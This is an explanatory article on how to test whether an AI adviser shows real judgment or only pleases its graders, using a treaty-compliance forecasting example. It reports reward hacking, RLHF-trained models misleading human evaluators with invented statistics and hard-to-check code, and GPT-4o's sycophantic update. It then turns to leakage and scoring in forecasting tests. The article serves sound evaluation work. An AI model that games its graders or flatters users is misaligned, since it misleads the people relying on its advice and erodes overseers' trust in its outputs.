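# Testing whether an AI system has real judgment or only pleases its graders

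## What separates real judgment from output that only pleases a grader

Developers train most AI chatbots and advisers partly on ratings. The system writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answers more common. Systems trained this way now give advice on medicine, law, money and public policy. A system can score well because its answers are right or because they look right to the scorer. When the right answer is also the one that looks right, people cannot tell from the score which reason explains it. A ministry or hospital needs a way to find out before it acts on a system's advice.

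The doubt is greatest for questions of judgment. *Judgment* means reaching well-founded conclusions on questions that no rule settles and whose answers are unknown or disputed when the system responds. For example, it takes judgment to estimate whether a government will keep a promise, but not to calculate a tax bill. A *grader* scores a system's output in training or testing, and can be a person, a model trained to imitate people's ratings, or a program. The grader's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want. Output is *grader-pleasing* when it scores well because it fits what the grader approves of, whether or not it is right.

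Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that member states may use to train AI, and a foreign ministry has bought an AI adviser to watch for breaches. An official asks whether a certain state will exceed the cap by 31 December 2027. The adviser replies with a probability, say 30%, and a page of reasons. Its developers trained it on ratings from arms-control analysts, who read thousands of such pages and scored each one. The analysts could score the sourcing, the tone and the fit with their own expectations, but they didn't yet know whether the state in question would break the cap. Anyone who grades a forecast before the event is in the same position.

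### How ratings train a system

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each response, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this cycle many times.

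People are too slow and expensive to rate every response, so most developers collect a limited set of human ratings, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict them, and use its predictions to score responses. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three easily confused quantities. True correctness is what everybody wants, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The human rating is what one person decides in a few minutes. The training reward is the reward model's automatic imitation of that rating. A weakness in the human rating, such as a preference for confident prose, carries over into the training reward.

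The update step uses only the score. If correct answers and confident-sounding answers both raise the score, training strengthens both habits, and on a hard question it is usually easier to sound confident than to be correct.

### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem before computer scientists did. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The version now in use is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

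*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model trained on ratings of such answers may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If it does, training against it makes answers longer without making them better.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a toy system that gives one of three answers to a prompt: a good one 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The grader correctly ranks the good answer above the middling one but mistakenly scores the bad answer highest. This grader looks fine on ordinary output because the bad answer rarely appears.

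The paper then increases the pressure with a formula that reweights answers by their scores. Letting the system write several drafts and keeping the top-scoring one has a similar effect, with easier arithmetic:

| Drafts to choose from | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

The average score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score, or who checked true quality at four drafts and then stopped, would not know anything was wrong.

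Goodhart's law does not always hold. If a grader gives every answer ten points too many, the ranking stays the same and optimising against the grader does no harm (an example adapted from Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a random error. Normally distributed errors do only slight damage among the highest-scoring outputs. But if enormous errors are common enough (formally, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), a higher score among those outputs goes with a worse result. So how often a grader errs matters less than whether its biggest errors fall on outputs that training can find.

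Training against a crude grader can raise a model's score without improving its judgment. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, using a program that scored answers by counting legal citations, legal jargon and words. The score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model filled its length limit with legal-sounding text and was cut off before it gave an answer. On the 35 or so questions it still answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. That is far too few answers to show improvement, but it hints that the model had kept its ability to answer correctly.

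Better graders help, but systems can still learn to fool them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used language models as graders and kept a stronger model aside as a check. Most systems reached the maximum score of 9 from the grader that trained them, but their scores from the stronger model eventually dropped. Larger graders only delayed the drop. When the graders reasoned before scoring, the stronger model's scores rose too, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the systems had learned to fool both. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of rising scores and falling quality across training methods and model sizes.

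Human graders need to find out when they were wrong to learn which advice to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the advisers apart, and followed the always-right one 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a gap the researchers treat as no real difference. Analysts rating the compute-cap adviser would get no feedback until the treaty deadline had passed.

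### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In 2024, Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether RLHF leads AI systems to mislead real people. They chose two tasks where they could establish the right answer. In the reading task, the system answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

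The researchers trained two versions of the reading system, one with a reward model fitted to human evaluations of arguments on this kind of question, and the other with a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had checked code with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

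The researchers then brought in 35 experienced readers, hired through a freelance marketplace, and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. The table gives the results. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators marked as correct, calculated only on questions that the system got wrong both before and after training.

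| Set-up | Time limit | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 3 minutes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so laziness does not explain the result. Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards, they were consistent and included invented statistics or well-chosen quotations from the passage. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Rewarding true correctness instead raised correctness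 and increased false acceptance much less, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause.

The team also tried to detect the wrong outputs from the model's internal activity, without evaluators. They started from a method that had scored 99.3% (where 50% is guessing) on a model deliberately built to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model in the reading task never saw the story. The system saw only a truncated version, which in roughly 86–88% of cases was too short to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognized a correct answer. When they supplied the full story, switched to a newer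 model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only the general-reward version and did no human study, so nobody has re-tested the jump from 41.0% to 65.1%, though the same flaw affects it. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that truncation is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the grader because real supervisors cannot read a long source for every answer. The critics' case is stronger where ordinary RLHF is concerned. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either limit, and its figures are weak evidence of how often a well-built system ends up misleading people. The set-up is still relevant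 to judgment, because a grader who cannot see the deciding fact is a flaw in a reading test but normal in forecasting. The parallel is only partial, since the adviser can at least read the available evidence and so is better placed than Wen's system was.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating passed 80%, but on a set of shopping-assistant questions, misleading half-truths rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%.

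### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 the same thing happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version's answers were *sycophantic*, meaning that they were geared to pleasing the user. They not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update.

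OpenAI's longer account lists the checks the update had passed. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on things like mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, so it had only their unease to weigh against the good results. It released the update on the strength of those results and later called that decision a mistake.

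The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that this and other changes together seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates in its A/B tests, so the update was partly tested on a measure it had just been trained to improve. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' clicks has produced this kind of failure in practice, but they think the evidence is weaker for training on hired annotators' ratings.

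### Where a test can tell the difference

Here, a system is *sound* if its answers follow the evidence and *hollow* if they follow only what its grader approves of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic difficulty in testing for this is that whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a system pursuing the grader's verdict behaves the same as one pursuing the real goal. More questions of that kind do not help, because a tester can tell the two apart only where they would answer differently.

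The ministry asks the compute-cap adviser how likely it is that each of two states is breaching the treaty. The first state has just opened a computing site twice as large as the treaty allows, and satellite pictures show it running. The evidence supports a very high probability, and the analysts who rated the adviser would have approved of one, so the adviser would say 97% whether it had real judgment or only pleased its graders. The ministry can't find out which kind of adviser it has from questions like this, however many it asks. The second state makes belligerent speeches about the treaty but cannot buy the chips it would need to break it. The analysts expect a breach because of the speeches. Here an adviser with real judgment might say 10%, while one that only pleases its graders might say 60%. The ministry can learn something from this question, but only if it has a way to know which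 answer deserves the credit, and most of the work in testing goes into finding one.

The word "hollow" describes where the answers come from and implies no plan to deceive. A system can produce high-scoring text with no representation of a grader, simply because training favoured that kind of text. Højmark and colleagues use the term *reward-seeking* more narrowly, for the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and they measure it by changing that belief.

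Most real systems probably combine some real judgment with some habits that only please graders. OpenAI says its reward signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, so a system trained on all of these may learn some of both. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes "kludges", patchworks of habits that were each rewarded somewhere in training, such as telling users what they want to hear. In training, a good enough patchwork behaves just like a system with a single coherent aim.

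The mixture can also change with the subject. Højmark's team treat reward-seeking as a property of a system on a particular kind of input, and decline to call a system reward-seeking in general. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by an author at the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a rougher impression from daily use: AI systems often barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that no program can check. This is one person's experience, and the models it mentions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, are no longer the newest, but it fits the mechanism, since training can only reward what a grader can see. The compute-cap adviser might show real judgment on chip shipments, where analysts could check its figures against customs records, but only please its graders on the intentions of a cabinet, so a good result on the first subject would not carry over to the second.

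### How much one pass is worth

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a test result supports the conclusion that a system has real judgment. It is the probability of the result if the system has real judgment, divided by the probability if the system only pleases graders. If 90% of systems with real judgment would pass a certain test, and 60% of systems that only please graders would also pass, the ratio for a pass is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5.

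The odds after a pass equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio. If a ministry thought its adviser equally likely to be sound or hollow, a pass would move its odds from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. The probability that the adviser is sound would rise only from 50% to 60%. If the ministry had started at 20%, a pass would bring it to about 27%.

A failure on the same test is stronger evidence than a pass. Only 10% of sound systems fail it, against 40% of hollow ones, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and the ministry's estimate that the system is sound drops from 50% to 20%. For a pass to be strong evidence, the tester needs to find questions that hollow systems get wrong. If only 10% of hollow systems passed while 90% of sound ones still did, the ratio would be 9 and a pass would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

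The ratio can also fall below 1. If flattery gets more thumbs-up than candour, a hollow system passes a popularity test more often than a sound one, so a pass should lower the tester's confidence that the system is sound. OpenAI's A/B test may have been such a test for sycophancy, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell. The 90% and 60% above are invented. Estimating these rates for a real test requires running it on systems already known to be sound or hollow, such as models deliberately trained to please a particular grader.

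## Choosing questions whose answers the system cannot already know

Once an event has happened, a tester can score a system's forecast against the outcome, regardless of whether graders liked the reasoning behind it. This works only if the system did not already have the answer, because a system that remembers the outcome or finds it with a search engine can get an excellent score without any judgment.

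### Building the question set

The ministry should first write down the claim it wants to test, in a form that could turn out false. For example, it could claim that over the next year, on questions about computing capacity and treaty compliance, the adviser's probabilities will have a lower Brier score than those of the ministry's own analysts. "The adviser is good at forecasting" would be too vague. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The adviser's 30% probability that the state will exceed the cap would score 0.09 if the state stays under it and 0.49 if the state exceeds it.

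The questions should come from the kind of decision the adviser will inform. The treaty question supplies only one outcome, possibly not until the end of 2027, so the ministry needs many smaller questions of the same sort, such as whether a state's next declaration will report more capacity than its last, or whether a regulator will grant a certain chip export licence by March. Ready-made questions save work, but most are about other things. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Half of them came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Some questions on Manifold, a betting site that also feeds such benchmarks, are about personal matters, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day.

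Each question needs a deadline and a named source that will settle it. Any threshold should come from a rule fixed beforehand, because a tester who picks it after seeing the figures can make the question as easy or as hard as they like. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asks whether UK growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The ministry should also fix the scoring rule in advance, including how it treats refusals to answer. Two models in that paper's tests declined some political questions. Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered, which could favour a system that skips the hard ones.

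Outcomes take months, so the ministry should start asking questions when it first considers the adviser, well before it signs a contract. It also needs proof of what the adviser said and when. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) has forecasters submit a cryptographic fingerprint of their probabilities and reveal the numbers only after the deadline, so nobody can revise a forecast or copy a rival's. A dated file of the adviser's forecasts, held by a third party, would give the ministry the same protection.

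### Leakage and the 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

Few developers want to wait months for a score, so most ask about *settled questions*, whose outcomes are already known. They choose a past date, try to limit the system to information from before that date, and score the answers immediately. The danger is *leakage*, in which the answer to a test question reaches the system by any route before it responds.

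In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, published the technical report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They tested their system on past questions, restricted its searches by date, and filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Danny Halawi, who had led work on an earlier forecasting system, questioned whether GPT-4o's knowledge really ended at its stated cutoff, and Nikos Bosse and colleagues published a rebuttal of the report. Paleka and colleagues explain why neither date filters nor stated cutoffs can be trusted, but say they have no proof that fixing such flaws would lower the published scores. A mediocre forecaster with leaked answers could have got the same result as a superb one, so the claim of superhuman forecasting remained unproven.

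Newer systems have done well under tighter controls. The best three agents that Wang and colleagues tested scored slightly better than the market price on 54 questions linked to the betting site Polymarket.

### Training text written after the event

Developers usually publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the approximate date at which a model's training text is supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Still, it is safer to ask only about events after the model's release date than to rely on the stated cutoff. Even that fails if the operator later adds news to the model's standing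 instructions.

Models have different training cutoffs, so one model can already know the answer to a question that is still a fair test for another. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore filters questions separately for each model.

A simpler approach is to tell the model to ignore what it learned after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions, of which 201 had settled before every model's cutoff and 276 after. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. On politics and geopolitics, the subjects a foreign ministry cares about, it closed only a third.

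Reading the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. The models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations, with hardly any mention of later events, but had larger gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064 on the Brier scale). *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's stated reasons into separate claims and checks the date of each. Methods like this can miss knowledge that affects the forecast but never appears in the stated reasons.

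Some of the remaining 52% may not be leakage, though. A model has recent background knowledge about the period around its cutoff, which helps it forecast nearby events even if it has never seen their outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have been in the training text. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061. The usual check for leakage, which compares scores before and after the cutoff, would have flagged all four. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate skill, recent background knowledge and leakage. A tester also needs evidence from outside the test, such as a comparison with a similar model that cannot have seen the answers.

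Researchers trained two copies of an open model on the same text, including news-style documents about the test questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no such documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a forecast score much better than it should. Suppose the adviser's honest forecast is 30% and the state does exceed the cap, giving a squared error of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error drops to about 0.12. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome multiplies the squared error by (1 − *w*)², so moving halfway removes three quarters of it. The benefit is greatest where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong. In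 the experiment, this formula fitted most groups of questions but overstated the effect on the hardest fifth.

Zhang and Stadie then looked for sudden changes in score at the cutoffs of commercial models and found one, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. They found no significant leakage in the other models at the dates they tested, but they could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

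Testers also go wrong by assuming that a model that doesn't know the answer would guess at random. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. On quarters from 2012 to 2024, a model whose training text ended in 2011 still ranked a strong quarter above a weak one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It had apparently learned enough about dates and eras to beat chance without any memory of the outcomes. Six of seven modern models beat a set of models that could not have seen the outcomes on the same questions, which is better evidence of memory than beating chance.

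### Search results that reveal the outcome

An AI system that can search the web can look up an answer it doesn't remember. To prevent this, testers often use the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the filter works. The study ran searches for about 390 settled questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened, and used a language model to rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

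| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks were mostly mundane. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

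The researchers then had a model forecast 93 of the questions. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, about the same as with no search at all and barely better than answering 50% every time (0.25). With only the leakiest pages it scored 0.108. This gap overstates how much leaks usually distort scores, because all 93 questions had at least one page that stated the answer and the model saw no clean pages alongside the leaky ones. The same model rated the leaks and made the forecasts, although its ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

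Even with leaky pages removed, search results can hint at later events, because a present-day search engine chooses which old pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the filter affects the final score. Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with a date filter, and with a date filter plus a second model that removed suspicious results. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with both filters and 72 with the date filter alone. Across the four models, dropping the second filter added 12.65 to 16.35 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model set-ups, so a careless filter could matter more than the choice of model. Not all of the added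 points came from leakage, because the second filter discarded more than half of the search results, including some legitimate schedules and predictions. An audit of 10,000 results that passed the second filter found later facts in only 1.37%.

### Questions written with hindsight

A question can reveal its answer even to a system with no memory and no search engine. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A tester in 2025 might include this question because its answer is already known. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so given the year of the test, a system can infer that the answer is no.

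The ministry could make the same mistake. If it collects settled questions in mid-2027 and includes one about a breach "by 31 December 2027", the answer has to be yes, because nobody could yet have confirmed a no. It can avoid this by including a question only if the answer, whatever it turned out to be, would be known by the time of the test. Paleka and colleagues report that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset break this rule, and at least 10% in another.

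Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset includes a question about whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so its appearance in a test suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset, without giving it any articles to read. On later questions, it picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

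Writing questions only from sources dated before the forecast prevents most of this, but it takes discipline. Wang and colleagues designed their procedure that way, yet they report that some questions in their first release were produced with the outcomes visible.

### Public tests used again

A *held-out question* is one that neither the system nor its developers could have used in training. Published questions do not stay held out for long, because their answers end up in the training text of later models and developers can adjust a system until it does well on a familiar test. The ministry should write its own questions, keep them private and use each one only once, because sending a question to a vendor's hosted system shows it to the vendor.

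Questions from betting sites pose a further problem because other people's forecasts are public too. A system that repeats the market price will match the crowd without any judgment of its own. Wang and colleagues therefore block 14 prediction-market sites. Paleka and colleagues instead suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. The second approach suits a ministry that already has good analysts and wants to know what the adviser adds.

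### Future questions or past ones

Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but questions about future events protect better against leakage. The archives in the last column below are fixed collections of documents saved before the forecast date.

| | Future questions | Past questions with screened web search | Past questions with a frozen archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for scores | Weeks to years | None | None |
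| Main cost | Delay, and each question works only once | Checking every page and losing some good ones | Building the archive and missing whatever it lacks |
| Leaks that can remain | Late answers, copied crowd forecasts | Memory, missed pages, hindsight in the questions | Memory, hindsight in the questions |

Questions about the future are safe only if the system answers before the outcome is known. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) excluded forecasts finished after the submission deadline because the agents could have looked up what had happened. The supply of such questions is also limited. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) got 104 matches in five weeks, even with a tournament that produced a clear result nearly every day. Questions about treaty compliance would produce outcomes much more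 slowly.

*FutureSim* (2026) gives agents a frozen archive of 7.36 million news articles and turns web search off. Wang and colleagues combine an archive with live search, and have a language model check each web page for leaks without seeing the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, and the checking cost about $1,200. When they checked 3,087 pages more carefully, they found only 14 that had wrongly got through. The archive alone, which contains nothing captured after the forecast date, gave agents about four fifths of the improvement they got from archive and web together, so leaked pages can't explain most of that improvement.

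None of this removes what a model learned in training. Past questions must be about events after its training cutoff, and Paleka and colleagues point out that the period available for such questions is shrinking as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. The ministry can use past questions to reject weak candidates quickly, but it should decide whether to rely on an adviser based on forecasts the adviser filed before anyone knew the outcomes.

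### How many questions are enough

Luck plays a large part in any short run of forecasts. Suppose the ministry wants to detect a difference of 0.017 between the adviser's average Brier score and its analysts'. Both answer every question, so it can subtract one score from the other each time and average the differences. The number of questions it needs is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is the difference it wants to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences, a measure of how much they vary from question to question. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting a difference of size *d* if there is one. With *s* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.017, the answer is about 610 questions. Halving the difference would quadruple the number.

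The value of 0.15 for *s* is an assumption, which follows from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula if the two forecasters typically differ by 15 percentage points on events that are about as likely as not. They calculate that it takes 348 forecasts to detect a difference of 0.02 and 1,392 to detect a difference of 0.01. These numbers are somewhat lower than the formula above would give because they are for a test that looks only for an improvement, not for a difference in either direction. If the adviser and the analysts disagree more sharply, *s* rises and more questions are needed, so the ministry should first estimate *s* from a small trial.

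On the same assumption, these are the smallest differences that tests of various sizes would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Number of questions | Detectable Brier difference |
|---|---|
| 54 (the market comparison by Wang and colleagues) | 0.057 |
| 104 (the World Cup) | 0.041 |
| 287 (all questions in Wang and colleagues' test) | 0.025 |
| 610 | 0.017 |

So the apparent tie between the best AI agents and the betting market could hide a real advantage for either.

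All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. If the ministry asks whether each of ten states will breach the cap, and a new export ban then cuts off chip supplies to all of them, that one event decides all ten questions. An adviser that happened to expect the ban gets credit for ten correct answers. The usual correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions in each related group and *r* is the correlation between their score differences. If the 610 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 165 independent ones.

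A test made of related questions can also reward gambling. In an example adapted from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a test has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. The honest forecast is 50% each time, for a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who always says two-thirds will average 0.22 if that is the true chance and 0.33 if it isn't. This strategy is worse on average but beats the honest forecast about half the time, so in a contest with many such gamblers, one of them will probably win. Adding more questions about the same events would not help. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single surprise decides the result. Wang and colleagues allow only one main question per family of events and at most two per armed conflict.

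## Scoring accuracy and calibration once outcomes are known

After a year, the outcomes of many of the adviser's filed forecasts will be known, and the ministry can score them. The adviser's Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score ranges from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer every time.

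### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose the adviser's own estimate of a breach is 30%, but it can report any number. If its estimate is right, its expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − *f*)² + 0.7 × *f*² = (*f* − 0.3)² + 0.21

The 0.21 stays the same whatever the adviser reports, and the other term is zero only if the adviser reports 30%. The same algebra works for any estimate. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the true estimate always gives the best expected score.

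If the ministry scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty for a 30% risk would be 0.3 + 0.4*f*, which is smallest when the forecast *f* is zero. An adviser that wanted a good score would therefore report no risk. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that under this rule the best strategy is nearly always to answer 0% or 100%.

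They also proposed the *Brier Index*, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50%. They first wrote that this index was strictly proper too, a mistake the ministry could easily repeat. Readers pointed out that on a single question the index is the plain-distance rule with its scale reversed, so it is not strictly proper there. The distortion almost disappears by ten independent questions, provided the tester averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

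Analysts' ratings of written advice offer no such protection.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single average hides where a score came from. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

To calculate calibration error, discrimination and base uncertainty, the tester groups the forecasts by stated probability. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the forecasts. *Discrimination* means giving different answers to cases that differ. The tester measures it as the squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened, averaged in the same way. *Base uncertainty* is that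 overall share multiplied by one minus itself, and it depends only on the questions.

Suppose the ministry asks 100 questions about whether particular states will miss a reporting deadline, and 20 of them do. Three advisers answer:

| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 happen; 5% on the other 80, of which 4 happen | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
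| C | 100% on B's 20 questions, 0% on B's 80 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A needs to know only that about a fifth of states miss such deadlines, and its forecasts don't show the ministry which states are most at risk. A system that only pleases graders could learn that rate from its training text, so passing a calibration test alone is little evidence of real judgment (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

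C picks out the same states as B but is overconfident. This fault is much easier to correct than A's. Once the ministry notices that events C puts at 100% happen about 80% of the time, and events C puts at 0% happen about 5% of the time, it can convert C's answers into B's. It can't do this with A's answers, because A gives the same answer for every state.

Developers often recalibrate a system's forecasts by fitting a curve to earlier ones and using it to make new ones more or less extreme. When they do, testers should adjust the human forecasts in the same way. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting depended on such an adjustment. It improved the system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, while the human crowd scored 0.0952 without any adjustment.

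Some developers no longer adjust their systems' forecasts to improve calibration. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the start-up Cassi, whose forecasting system is among the best, says it skips this step because current models are already broadly well calibrated. If Cassi is right, calibration does little to distinguish one modern system from another.

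The adviser can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the subject that matters. If it says 70% every time, and 90% of the chip-shipment events happen but only 50% of the cabinet decisions do, it may look perfectly calibrated on the two together. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a similar problem in human crowds. In an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts, crowd forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

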